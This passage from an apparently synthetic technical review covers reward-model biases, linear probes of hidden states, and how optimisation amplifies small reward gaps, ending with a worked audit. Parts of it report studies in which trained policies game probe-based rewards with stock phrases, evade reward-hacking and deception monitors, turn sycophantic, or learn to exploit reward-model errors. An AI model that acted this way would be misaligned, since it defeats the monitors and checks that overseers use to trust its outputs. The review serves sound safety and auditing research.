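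After the deletion, w_r has no component along the average difference, so the bias is guaranteed to have an average effect of exactly zero on the pairs used to find the direction. The informative results are therefore the ones on new data and on qualities that the deletion should not change.

In the length experiment, five reward models compared a correct solution with an incorrect one. The table shows what percentage of the time they preferred the correct one before and after the deletion.

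| Reward model | Short correct solution | Long correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 81.2 → 81.9 | 56.2 → 75.5 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9 → 84.5 | 71.0 → 81.4 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3 → 78.9 | 67.5 → 75.9 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2 → 75.3 | 67.7 → 69.8 |
| DeBERTa | 49.5 → 45.8 | 83.7 → 46.6 |

The first three models had penalised long solutions heavily enough to hide part of their preference for correct ones, and the deletion restored most of it. In DeBERTa, an older and smaller model, the 83.7 per cent had come from a bias towards long solutions, and after the deletion the model chose correct solutions slightly less often than chance. Deleting a bias can therefore make a model choose correct solutions more often only if its reward head already uses correctness.

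For uncertainty, putting a hedge in front of the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy by 22.6 points on average before the deletion. Afterwards, the effect ranged from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 3.6. The models' preference for direct answers also came to depend more on whether they ranked the answers correctly. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, Skywork Llama 8B had preferred the direct form of a correct answer to the hedged form about 99 per cent of the time, whether or not it ranked that question's answers correctly. After the deletion, it preferred the direct form in 65 per cent of the questions it got right and 34 per cent of those it got wrong. Some of this difference could be a selection effect, because a high score for the direct answer makes the model more likely both to get the question right and to prefer that answer to its hedged version.

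Position bias, a preference for answers at certain places in a list, was harder to remove. On multiple-choice mathematics questions, the standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions fell from 27.7 to 4.3 points for DeBERTa, but only from 10.8 to 7.9 for the AllenAI model. It didn't fall for Skywork Llama 8B.

Each deletion lowered average accuracy on *RewardBench 2* by less than a point, though the AllenAI model lost 1.9 points without its length direction. Accuracy can stay nearly the same even when scores change a lot. In one Skywork model, deleting the uncertainty direction shrank the average gap between the scores of good and bad responses from 20.2 to 5.2 points but hardly changed their ranking. The direction must have overlapped with much of what separated good responses from bad ones. In the toy example, mean projection caused the same problem by halving the weight on quality.

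*SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) suppresses sparse-autoencoder features that respond to style, in layers before the reward head. Across six reward models, this raised accuracy by an average of 7.3 points on the hard part of the benchmark RM-Bench, where the worse response has the more elaborate formatting. The formatting features were concentrated in the early layers, so suppressing them there can also block uses of style that an edit to the head would miss.

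### Why sycophancy and model style resist

A linear edit did not fix sycophancy. The five reward models preferred agreement in 24 to 63 per cent of cases where a user suggested a wrong answer to a question the model could otherwise get right. *One Bias After Another* deleted the direction that separates agreeing from disagreeing. On one benchmark, this reduced how often Skywork Qwen 8B preferred agreement with wrong suggestions from 36.5 to 16.0 per cent, but it also reduced how often the model preferred accepting helpful corrections, from 57.0 to 16.8 per cent. On mathematics questions, the AllenAI model preferred agreement with wrong suggestions more often than before, and its acceptance of corrections fell from 96 to 28 per cent.

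The reward head should reward agreement only when the user is right. Only an earlier layer can compute whether the user is right, as with comparing a named city with the correct one. In the five models, linear classifiers trained to distinguish agreement with a right user from agreement with a wrong one had AUCs between 0.49 and 0.77. Where the AUC is near 0.5, refitting the head would probably fail too, although it worked on Waterbirds.

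The case for model style is weaker. The reward models gave somewhat higher scores to text typical of certain language models. For example, Skywork Llama 8B's scores correlated at 0.25 with how typical a response was of Qwen2.5 7B, and at −0.21 with how typical it was of Llama 2 7B. *One Bias After Another* argues that a single linear edit can't remove this preference because the signal depends on the prompt and mixes with content. But deleting one direction reduced the AUC of a new style classifier to about 0.54 in four of the five models, much as it did for position. Deleting a style direction and measuring the correlations again would be a more direct test.

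### Repairs under optimisation

A repaired head that ranks fixed responses well may still work poorly when a policy is trained to maximise its score. Selecting the highest-scoring of 64 responses is a mild form of this optimisation. Deleting the length direction raised the average accuracy of the selected mathematics solutions from 62.1 to 62.8 per cent, but the whole gain came from DeBERTa. On open-ended prompts, the repair improved the length-adjusted win rate for four models and significantly reduced it for the AllenAI model, which had shown the largest gain in the length experiment.

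Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter policy against a Skywork reward model with an added length penalty. At the strongest penalty, responses were 170 tokens long, compared with 204 without it. But the policy also expressed more confidence, and its accuracy on open trivia questions was 41 per cent instead of 56. Training without the penalty had left confidence and accuracy at their original levels. The penalty acted directly on the token count, so the experiment did not test an edited head, but both penalising a bias and editing the head can push a policy towards another bias that the reward still favours.

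They also prove that no score computed on a fixed test set can rule this out, even if the testers know the true quality of every response in it. The proof uses four starting policies with the same test set, original reward and edited reward. Optimising the edited reward improves the first policy without adding a bias, improves the second but adds a new bias, replaces the old bias in the third with a new one without improving its responses, and makes the fourth's responses worse. Developers can tell these outcomes apart only by optimising a policy against the edited reward and measuring both its quality and its other biases.

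The size of the score gaps matters here too. Policy training usually includes a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the starting model. The best policy then gives response y a probability proportional to

π_start(y) · e^(r(y)/β)

where π_start is the starting model and r is the reward. Only the ratio r/β counts. If deleting the uncertainty direction shrank every gap to about a quarter, as it did the average gap in the Skywork model, it would weaken the optimisation as much as quadrupling β, even though the ranking of responses stayed the same.

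### Using a probe as the reward

A refitted head is a probe whose output developers then optimise. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, points out that the head's accuracy on the responses it was tested on doesn't guarantee accuracy on those an optimised policy will produce. If a feature merely accompanied the concept in the probe's training data, the policy can raise its score by producing that feature without the concept.

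Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) showed this on a small scale in *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a student project for a Stanford reinforcement learning course. They trained a half-billion-parameter language model to combine given numbers into a target number. A linear probe on its hidden states predicted whether a solution was correct with an AUC of 0.982. Choosing the solution with the highest probe score out of 16 raised accuracy from 55 to 67 per cent. But when they trained the model with the probe's score as the only reward, the score rose from 0.45 to 0.99 in 100 steps, while accuracy fell from 57 to 32 per cent.

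In a second run, which started from an earlier version of the model, accuracy fell from 30 to 17 per cent. The policy learned to fill its reasoning with phrases such as "let me" and "step by step". Yeung and Ramaswamy had fitted the probe to responses from the first run's starting model, in which such stock phrases had a correlation of 0.32 with correctness. After the second run, every response contained several kinds of these phrases, and the correlation was 0.03. Multiplying the probe's score by the result of an exact checker prevented the collapse, because a wrong solution could then score at most 0.1.

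Yeung and Ramaswamy also report that the probe's direction had no causal effect before the training but gained one during it. The evidence is thin. Steering along the direction gave an accuracy 8 points higher than steering along a random one, but with about 97 test cases per condition the standard error is roughly 6 points, and doubling the steering strength reversed the sign of the difference.

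Larger studies report related failures. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) found that simple linear probes for reward hacking were very sensitive to response length and became easy to evade as responses grew during training. *The Obfuscation Atlas* found that training against a deception probe in a coding environment where cheating arises naturally can produce either an honest model or one that deceives and evades the probe.

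The training algorithm affects how a policy can evade a probe. *The Most Forbidden Technique Is Not Always Forbidden*, a post on LessWrong, explains that standard policy-gradient methods never compute gradients through the probe. The reward only makes whole responses more or less likely, so it puts no direct pressure on the policy to rearrange its hidden states. The student project used such a method, and its policy still evaded the probe by changing what it wrote.

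Some attempts have worked. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, used a probe inside the reward model to penalise signs of sycophancy, and optimising the adjusted reward made several open models less sycophantic. A drop in sycophancy alone wouldn't show whether the models also stopped accepting correct suggestions, a side effect that *One Bias After Another* found. *Features as Rewards* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, uses probe readings as rewards on open-ended tasks. Goodfire reports that this reduced hallucinations without side effects and that the probe still worked as a monitor afterwards. If that result holds up, a probe can keep working after being optimised, but developers would need to compare theirs with an independent measure of the concept throughout training to check that it still works.

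## Language models whose hidden states hold answers they do not give

A policy's output is a probability for every possible next token, not a single score. Its output layer gives each token v a logit, u_v · h, where h is the final hidden state after normalisation and u_v is the token's weight vector, and a fixed formula turns the logits into probabilities. If a question allows only Yes or No, the answer depends on the margin between two logits:

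m = (u_Yes − u_No) · h

The margin m has the same form as a reward head's score, but a policy uses it differently. Suppose m is 6 for "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and 3 for "Sydney is the capital of Australia". A reward model with those scores would score the true statement higher. A policy that answers Yes whenever m is positive would answer Yes to both, even though m is higher for the true statement.

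With an open question, the probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and assigns "Sydney" a probability of 0.6 and "Canberra" 0.3. Always picking the most likely token produces "Sydney", while sampling produces "Canberra" about 30% of the time. The output probabilities already include the right answer, so finding it doesn't require a probe. The stronger claim is that hidden states contain answers that no score based on the output probabilities would reveal.

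In *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) applied a linear classifier to the hidden states of the exact answer tokens and detected errors better than existing methods. Their classifiers generalised only between tasks that need similar skills, which is evidence against a universal truth signal. Servedio (2025) objects that such studies often use synthetic statements, which may differ from what a model writes itself.

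### Answers that a thousand samples do not produce

The best evidence for the stronger claim comes from Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*. They asked three open models about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question they collected 1,000 sampled answers and the one that the model gives when it always picks the likeliest token. They added the right answer from the database Wikidata if the model hadn't produced it, and had a language model mark every candidate. They define knowledge of a fact relative to a way of scoring answers:

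K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs of a right and a wrong answer

External knowledge is K for a score that uses only the model's token probabilities. The external scores tested were the answer's probability, a version adjusted for length, and P(True), the probability that the model replies "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. Internal knowledge is K for a score that can also use hidden states, in this case a linear probe for correctness. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a higher K than every external score. The test questions excluded the people and things in the probe's training questions, to stop the probe from memorising facts.

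The table shows their example for Gemma 2 9B, which had to name the company that makes the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58.

| Candidate | Right? | Probability | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
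| BMW engines | no | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly, although it gives even the best answer a probability below one half. "Volvo Buses" never appeared in the 1,000 samples.

Across all the questions, the probe's K was on average 40 per cent higher than that of the best external score. The relative gap was 57 per cent for Gemma, 48 per cent for Mistral 7B and 14 per cent for Llama 3 8B. A smaller experiment with Qwen3 32B found a gap of 12.5 per cent. In 9 per cent of questions, the model never produced a right answer in 1,000 samples, but when one was added to the candidates, the probe ranked it above every wrong one. The share falls to 7.2 per cent when counting only those questions where the model also gave the right answer a probability below 0.01.

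A badly placed Yes-or-No threshold can't explain these results, because K compares answers to the same question and any constant offset cancels. The way the candidate answers were collected does bias K against the answer's probability as a score, since the wrong answers are ones the model tends to produce. This bias doesn't affect P(True), which was the best external score throughout.

The size of the gap is less certain. Gekhman and colleagues call it a lower bound because a better internal score may exist, but a better external score may exist too. They tried only three external scores, and none was trained on labelled answers, unlike the probe. The correct answers they added when the model never produced one also use Wikidata's wording, while the wrong answers use the model's, so the probe might favour an added answer for its tidy name. Adding wrong names from Wikidata as well would test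 this.

The probe was only modestly useful for choosing answers. Picking the answer it scored highest among the 1,000 samples raised average accuracy from 21.2 to 23.7 per cent, while picking the most probable sample gave 22.3. For Gemma, which had the largest gap in K, accuracy rose by only one percentage point. Adding the right answer when the model hadn't sampled it would have raised the average to 32.0 per cent, so accuracy was limited partly by what the models generated.

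### Causal questions with surprising answers

*Causal Tongue-Tie* tests for the gap with prompts that contradict common sense. A typical item is a description of an imaginary world in which smoking prevents lung cancer, followed by a Yes-or-No question about that world. On 80 such items, eight chat models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters answered between 35.0 and 52.5 per cent correctly. For every model, a linear probe on the prompt's last token got at least 96.9 per cent right, although the researchers had fitted it only to items that agree with common sense.

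Each item has a counterfactual partner that reverses cause and effect, so the right answer flips while most of the wording stays the same. The researchers count a model as encoding the answer only if the probe's output flips too. They also use the differences between partners' hidden states to derive a direction to intervene on. For comparison, they derive a sham direction in the same way from items about made-up things and draw a random direction of the same rank.

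They removed each direction at layer 27 of 28 in Qwen2.5 7B and used the KL divergence to measure how much the model's outputs for the two partners still differed. Removing the counterfactual direction reduced the difference by 96.3 per cent, the sham direction by 31.7 per cent, and the random one hardly at all. So the end of the network uses something along the counterfactual direction. But erasing the label with LEACE reduced the difference by only 21.6 per cent, so much of the effect probably comes from other differences between the partners, such as which noun comes first. The test also used 30 pairs that agree with common sense, not the items that the models get wrong.

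Pushing the hidden state along the direction changed accuracy on the surprising items by at most 2.5 points. Replacing the whole last-token state with one from a matched common-sense item corrected 57 per cent of 42 wrong answers. But so little of the network runs after the replacement that the new answer largely comes from the copied state, which makes this weak evidence about what the original state contained.

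The controls leave the main result in some doubt. The reported probe selectivities imply that a probe trained on shuffled labels scored above 60 per cent, well above chance, which may point to a leak between training and test data. By the study's own account, the original labels are also partly confounded with the format of the question. It therefore relies on stricter items, which separate "a causes b" from "a and b share a cause" and "a and b merely occur together". On these, both the probe and the answers of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model were right every time, so there was no gap between them. With more varied wording, the accuracy of the answers on one kind of item fell to 37.5 per cent, but the probe's accuracy fell further, to 16.7 per cent.

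Changing the form of the question closed most of the gap on the original items. Qwen2.5 7B got 26.3 per cent right when it had to say Yes or No, and 98.8 per cent when it had to choose between options A and B, each stating one causal direction. The model can therefore give the answer, but a Yes-or-No question usually doesn't elicit it.

### Right margins with a wrong threshold

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) measured how much of the verdict in a model's hidden states shows up in the margin m. They gave language models a set of premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and each of the others differed from a valid one by a single edit. Qwen3 0.6B answered Yes every time, but a probe on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC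 of 0.964.

The margin alone reached 0.887. It was positive for every conclusion, with a mean 4.6 standard deviations above zero, so the model answered Yes whatever the evidence. Villuri and colleagues fitted only a new threshold, about 2.93, on 29 of the 30 logical structures in the data, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each structure. Accuracy rose from 50 to 81 per cent. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect, because it moved the average margin to zero and largely preserved the ranking.

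The table compares the models' answers with the margin and the probe.

| Task and model | Answers | Margin AUC | Probe AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, Qwen3 0.6B | always Yes | 0.887 | 0.964 |
| Logic, Qwen3 4B | 93.2% right | 0.979 | 0.989 |
| Logic, Qwen3 8B | 84.8% right | 0.980 | 0.989 |
| Maze, short paths, Qwen3 0.6B | always Yes | 0.587 | 0.704 |
| Maze, long paths, Qwen3 0.6B | always Yes | 0.538 | 0.581 |

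The 8-billion-parameter model did worse than the smaller one mainly because 113 of its replies contained neither Yes nor No. Applying one fitted threshold to its margin gave the right answer 94.2 per cent of the time, so on the logic task the output probabilities contain nearly everything the probe finds. Part of what the probe finds is plausibility rather than logic. Many of the edited conclusions are implausible in themselves, so a probe on runs without the premises still reached 0.817 for the smallest model.

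The maze task removes that cue. An ant follows a list of moves such as "3 units left", and the candidate conclusion states where it ends up. Each wrong position is the correct endpoint of another path, so a probe that sees only the candidate scores exactly 0.5. On paths of four to six moves, the margin and the probe both score close to chance. Villuri and colleagues take this as a sign that their method does not produce false positives.

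The results for short paths, of two or three moves, fit the main conclusion less well. The probe's AUC is 0.20 above chance and the margin's is 0.09 above, so by this measure more than half of the readable signal is missing from the margin. The maze probe is weak, but its advantage over the margin is larger than any on the logic task.

A bad threshold doesn't explain the results of the other two studies either. The threshold has no effect on K, and in *Causal Tongue-Tie* recalibrating the Yes and No probabilities barely changed accuracy. Answer labels can cause a different failure, which moving a threshold can't correct. When Villuri and colleagues had models reply "B" for a supported conclusion and "A" otherwise, the margin of the 4-billion-parameter model had an AUC of 0.03 with one ordering of the options, meaning it ranked almost every pair the wrong way round.

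### What hidden states add to the visible text

When a model writes its own answer, the text can show whether the answer is right. Villuri and colleagues asked models to write the conclusion, and compared hidden-state probes with a classifier that used ten features of the visible answer, such as its length, format and completeness. With labels based on matching keywords, the classifier had an AUC of 0.870 on new structures and the probe 0.856. With labels from two stronger language models, under strict marking, the classifier had an AUC of 0.947 and the 4-billion-parameter model's probe 0.818. Combining the ten features with the probe gave no further improvement.

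The explanation is that these models failed mostly by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions, which a word count can detect. In Gekhman and colleagues' questions, the right and wrong answers are both short names, so length and completeness should help much less. The result shows that a probe's accuracy on generated text should be compared with a baseline that uses only the text, as with the safety probes that relied on textual evidence. It does not show that the hidden states contain nothing more.

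Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measured how much a hidden-state probe improves on a baseline that combines the answer's text, token probabilities, agreement between repeated samples and the prompt. For Llama 3.1 8B, adding the probe raised the AUC by 0.004 on an open-ended task and by 0.039 on multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. The open-ended task, detecting invented catalogue numbers, left little room for a larger gain. The same numbers could occur in training and test data, and for Qwen2.5 7B the number alone gave an AUC of 0.983. The multiple-choice gain is more informative, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.026 to 0.052.

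How much hidden states add also depends on what the probe predicts. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), hidden states improved predictions of correctness by about 3 points or less over features of the prompt, which is within the noise, but improved predictions of whether the model would refuse or make something up by 7.4 points. The paper's explanation is that refusing is the model's own decision, which its hidden states must encode, while correctness also depends on the world. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) finds that hidden states early in the reasoning add little across questions once the baseline includes difficulty, but still separate right from wrong answers to the same question. K also compares answers to the same question, so this result supports Gekhman and colleagues' approach.

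### Probes on other models

If a model's hidden states contain private information about its own errors, a probe on them should predict those errors better than a probe on another model's states. Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Masked by Consensus* with Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on three sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. Each probe used the hidden state at the end of the question to predict whether a given model would answer correctly.

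On the full test sets, probes on another model's hidden states did about as well as probes on the model's own states for two of the three models on factual questions, and for all three on mathematics. Much of what these probes detect is therefore probably how hard a question is, which any capable model can represent.

The models were both right or both wrong on about 80 per cent of factual questions and 75 per cent of mathematics problems. A probe on Gemma can therefore predict Llama's success by predicting Gemma's. To remove this shortcut, Ashuach and colleagues trained the probes on all the questions but tested them only on those that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a model's own states now had an advantage of about 5 per cent, which was statistically significant in all nine comparisons. This advantage appeared in the early to middle layers and grew with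 depth, which is consistent with the model retrieving facts from its own memory. A model's own states still had no advantage on mathematics problems.

The test on disagreements may exaggerate the advantage. The Gemma probe learned to treat signs that Gemma will succeed as signs that Llama will too, but when the two models disagree, Gemma's success means Llama's failure. In these cases the probe lacks information about Llama and also relies on a signal that points to the wrong answer. This error can occur only if Gemma's states contain information about Gemma's own success, so the result is still evidence that such information exists.

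These probes also measure something different from what Gekhman and colleagues measured. A hidden state can indicate that the model will answer wrongly without containing the right answer. Repeating the comparison with probes that rank candidate answers would show whether a probe trained on another model's hidden states ranks them equally well.

### A paper that reversed its conclusion

*Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) originally reported that five models encode much more about correctness than their outputs use. As of December 2026, the same preprint's record has a new abstract and a title with the opposite message, *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, although it is still labelled version 1.

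In the first version, Armstrong and colleagues used 50 questions to compute the average difference between the hidden states of right and wrong answers, then scored new answers by their projection onto that direction. On ARC-Challenge, a set of four-option school science questions, this raised Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy from 48 to 80 per cent. On TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, it raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 29 to 80 per cent.

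The baseline figures of 48 and 29 per cent came from scoring each option's text separately by its average log-probability per token. The model was never given the options together, and a right answer in unusual wording could score lower than a wrong one in familiar wording. The new abstract covers 12 models and compares the direction with the letter a model outputs when given all the options. On tests of knowledge, the direction did worse in all 36 comparisons. The original gap seems to have come mostly from the poor scoring method. Similarly, offering a choice between A and B recovered the answers in *Causal Tongue-Tie*.

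TruthfulQA remains an exception. It supplied the paired answers in *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), where probes reached AUCs of 0.80 to 0.97 and output-based methods reached 0.44 to 0.64. But a probe fitted to TruthfulQA may learn to detect a trait that its true answers share, such as caution, rather than their truth. Armstrong and colleagues interpret their TruthfulQA direction as separating calibrated answers from overconfident ones. In the three smaller models, a direction fitted to science questions raised accuracy on TruthfulQA by only 5 to 13 points, compared with 38 to 45 for the direction fitted to TruthfulQA. A text-only classifier trained on the same 50 questions would show how much the results depend on wording.

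The first version also reported a test on open questions in which the science direction did not help. A model wrote five answers to each trivia question, and using the science direction to choose among them gave 35.3 per cent accuracy, slightly below the 36.0 per cent of the model's default answers. Choosing a correct answer whenever there was one among the five would have given 46.7 per cent.

### Whether the model uses what the truth probe reads

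These comparisons all measure what a probe can read. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested which parts of a truth probe's signal affect the output. They told Gemma 2 9B to give wrong answers when judging whether factual statements were true or false. A truth direction at layer 20 still separated true from false statements with an AUC of 0.98, although only about 40 per cent of the model's answers were correct.

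With a sparse autoencoder at that layer, the probe's output is approximately Σ f_i (w · d_i), where w is the probe's direction, and f_i and d_i are the activation and direction of feature i. Tiwari and colleagues ranked the 16,384 features by the size of w · d_i, which measures how strongly each feature affects the probe's output. They also ranked them by the gradient of the margin between the logits for "True" and "False", which estimates how sensitive the model's answer is to each feature. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

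The researchers then subtracted chosen features from the hidden state and let the later layers run. Removing features that were high on both lists flipped 13 per cent of answers with 16 features and 27 per cent with 54. Removing features that only the probe weighted heavily flipped 6 per cent, and removing random features flipped 1 per cent. Removing the probe-only features changed the probe's output most, by 24 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for the shared ones. When the researchers chose features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the gap in flipped answers narrowed, with 12.2 per cent for shared features and 8.5 per cent for probe-only ones.

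Choosing the shared features partly by their effect on the output did not guarantee the result, because removing only the 16 features with the largest gradients flipped just 5.4 per cent of answers. Removing a set chosen for its actual contribution to the probe's output, which takes account of how active each feature is, flipped 17.6 per cent, close to the 18.1 per cent from removing the whole truth direction. So the model uses the direction, but a feature's alignment with the probe is a poor guide to its effect. These figures do not measure how much the model relies on truth overall, because the removals may have been incomplete.

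In a run with 800 statements, removing 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, but this did not make the model honest. Accuracy fell from 40.3 to 33.0 per cent, a net loss of 58 correct answers, so 74 of the 90 changed answers must have gone from right to wrong and 16 from wrong to right.

A feature's activation f_i is never negative, so subtracting a feature that supports "True" can only lower the margin for "True", at least for small changes. Making a lying model honest requires raising that margin for true statements and lowering it for false ones, because the model calls true statements false and false statements true. The information about truth must therefore stay in place while its effect on the answer reverses. Tiwari and colleagues instead removed part of that information, which pushed answers towards "False" whether or not the statement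 was true.

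## How an auditor should read a probe result

An auditor might use a probe to monitor a model, to explain its scores or to predict how a policy will behave after training, and each purpose needs different evidence. For monitoring, the probe's output only has to correlate reliably with the concept. An explanation also needs evidence that the score depends on the concept. To make a prediction, the auditor has to know how large that dependence is, because training can turn a tiny difference in reward into a large difference in behaviour.

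A probe can work well as a monitor even if nothing in the model uses the information it detects. Its usefulness depends on how often its flags are correct on real traffic. Suppose a probe flags 90 per cent of false responses and 5 per cent of true ones. On a test set that is half false, 95 per cent of its flags are correct. If only 1 per cent of responses in real traffic are false, out of 10,000 responses it flags 90 false and 495 true ones, so 15 per cent of its flags are correct. The developer also has to retest the probe whenever the policy changes, especially if training used the probe as a reward.

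### From a reward gap to a trained policy

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives the best policy for this objective, and *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a short proof that it is the only one. For a single prompt, the objective equals

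E[r] − β · KL(π, π_start) = β log Z − β · KL(π, π*)

where π*(y) = π_start(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z is the policy already given for this kind of training, and Z is the constant that makes its probabilities add up to 1. On the right, the policy π appears only in the last term. That KL divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the best policy.

Now take two responses to the same prompt, A and B, and let A score δ points higher. Z cancels in the ratio of their probabilities:

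π*(A) / π*(B) = [π_start(A) / π_start(B)] · e^(δ/β)

Training to the optimum therefore multiplies the odds of A against B by e^(δ/β). It multiplies the odds of a false response against a true one by the same factor if falsehood adds δ to the score and the two groups' scores don't otherwise differ.

A head that almost ignores a concept can still have a large effect on the policy. If δ is 0, the odds stay the same, but if δ is 0.2 and β is 0.05, they are multiplied by e⁴, or about 55. A model that made false claims 1 per cent of the time would then make them 36 per cent of the time. Nadaf found that the Skywork model's scores for the two responses in a correctness pair differed by 4.5 points on average. A gap of 0.2 is about 4 per cent of that, so it is easy to dismiss.

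Real training may stop far short of this optimum. If the rewards for a prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the optimal policy's KL divergence from the starting model is σ²/(2β²), which is 800 for σ = 2 and β = 0.05. A run that stops at a divergence of 10 can earn no more reward on average than the optimum for β = 0.45, where the same gap of 0.2 multiplies the odds by only 1.6. Best-of-n sampling with 16 candidates would multiply them by about 1.2. So to predict a policy's behaviour, the auditor needs to know both the gap and how strongly the developer will optimise the reward.

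### Concepts that spread without a reward of their own

Even with δ = 0, a concept can become more common if it tends to occur together with something that the reward model does favour. Suppose a reward head ignores truth but adds half a point for a confident tone. In the starting model's responses, 80 per cent of the false ones sound confident, compared with 50 per cent of the true ones. With β = 0.1, the odds of a false response rise by a factor of

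(0.8 · e⁵ + 0.2) / (0.5 · e⁵ + 0.5) ≈ 1.59

Here the factor can't exceed 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, however strong the optimisation, because once every response sounds confident, rewarding confidence no longer favours false ones. This limit doesn't apply when the reward directly favours falsehood.

The general rule comes from evolutionary biology. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that the average level of a trait changes in one training step by

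ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

where s measures the trait in a response and ω is the response's new probability divided by its old one. This is the Price equation, which biologists use for traits under natural selection. It holds in this form when the measure s itself doesn't change during the step. A trait spreads if the responses that have it gain probability, whether or not it is the reason they gain it.

Soubki and colleagues tested this on a half-billion-parameter model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included a suggested answer from another person, but the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. They varied how often the suggestions were right during training and ran each setting three times. When the suggestions were right 10 or 25 per cent of the time, the trained models were almost unaffected by wrong suggestions. At 50 per cent, one of the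 three models learned to follow nearly every wrong suggestion, and at both 75 and 90 per cent, two of the three did. A suggestion that is right half the time is correct more often than a random guess among four options, so copying it presumably increased the model's reward before it had learned the arithmetic.

The equation's estimate of the final change was within 0.016 of the measured one in every setting. This is a good check on the sampling, but the equation is an identity, so it would hold whatever caused the change. Soubki and colleagues point out that it also doesn't forecast anything, because ω is known only after the step. Forecasting would be hard, since models trained with equally reliable suggestions in these runs ended up behaving in opposite ways. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research,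 introduces a related framework that measures which training pressures make a trait more common.

A policy can also pick up unrewarded behaviour by generalising from the responses it was rewarded for. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Sam Marks and colleagues taught a language model about errors that reward models supposedly make, then trained it to exploit some of them. The model went on to exploit others that its training had never rewarded. The formula for π* would predict no change in those behaviours, because it treats each response separately. The model had apparently learned to produce whatever it had been told reward models score highly, which an auditor could not have discovered by measuring the reward model alone.

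### A worked audit

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a reward model with a linear head penalises false claims. The auditor writes 400 questions, each with a true and a false reply that differ only in the answer. Across the set, each answer appears in true replies as often as in false ones. Before scoring the replies, the auditor decides how small a gap in reward between true and false replies would count as negligible.

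The auditor trains a probe on the reward model's final hidden states, using questions that share no answers with the test questions. The probe ranks the true reply above the false one in 95 per cent of the test pairs. A classifier that sees only the words of the reply scores 50 per cent, as expected with balanced answers. The same kind of probe reaches 94 per cent on the language model from which the reward model was built. The reward model therefore encodes truth for these questions, and most of that probably comes from pretraining.

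The true replies score 0.05 points higher on average, and the 400 differences have a standard deviation of 2. The standard error is therefore 2/√400 = 0.1, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about ±0.2, from −0.15 to 0.25. This rules out a one-point penalty for falsehood, but it doesn't show that the penalty is zero.

Whether the interval is narrow enough depends on how the developer will use the reward. If the auditor can accept training that changes the odds of a false reply by at most a factor of 2, the gap must be smaller than β · log 2. For the run that stops at a KL divergence of 10, where β is effectively 0.45, the limit is 0.31, and the whole interval lies within it. For training that reaches the optimum at β = 0.05, the limit is 0.035. To get an interval of ±0.035, the auditor would need about 12,800 pairs instead of 400, or pairs whose differences vary much less.

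The standard deviation of the score gap matters as well as its average. A reward model normally gives the same text the same score, so a standard deviation of 2 is not measurement noise. On a typical question, one of the two replies scores more than a point higher, and about half the time it is the false one. If a policy can give only these two replies and starts by giving the false one 10 per cent of the time, normally distributed gaps of this size would raise that share to about 32 per cent at β = 0.45 and about 48 per cent at β = 0.05, even with an average gap of zero. Training moves the policy towards whichever reply scores higher, and because the policy mostly gave the true reply to begin with, most of the changes are for the worse.

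A policy can word the same answer in many ways, so a true answer that scores badly in one wording may score well in another. The auditor should reword each reply several times and check whether the score gap between true and false replies persists. But an average gap near zero isn't enough to predict that training will leave the rate of false claims unchanged.

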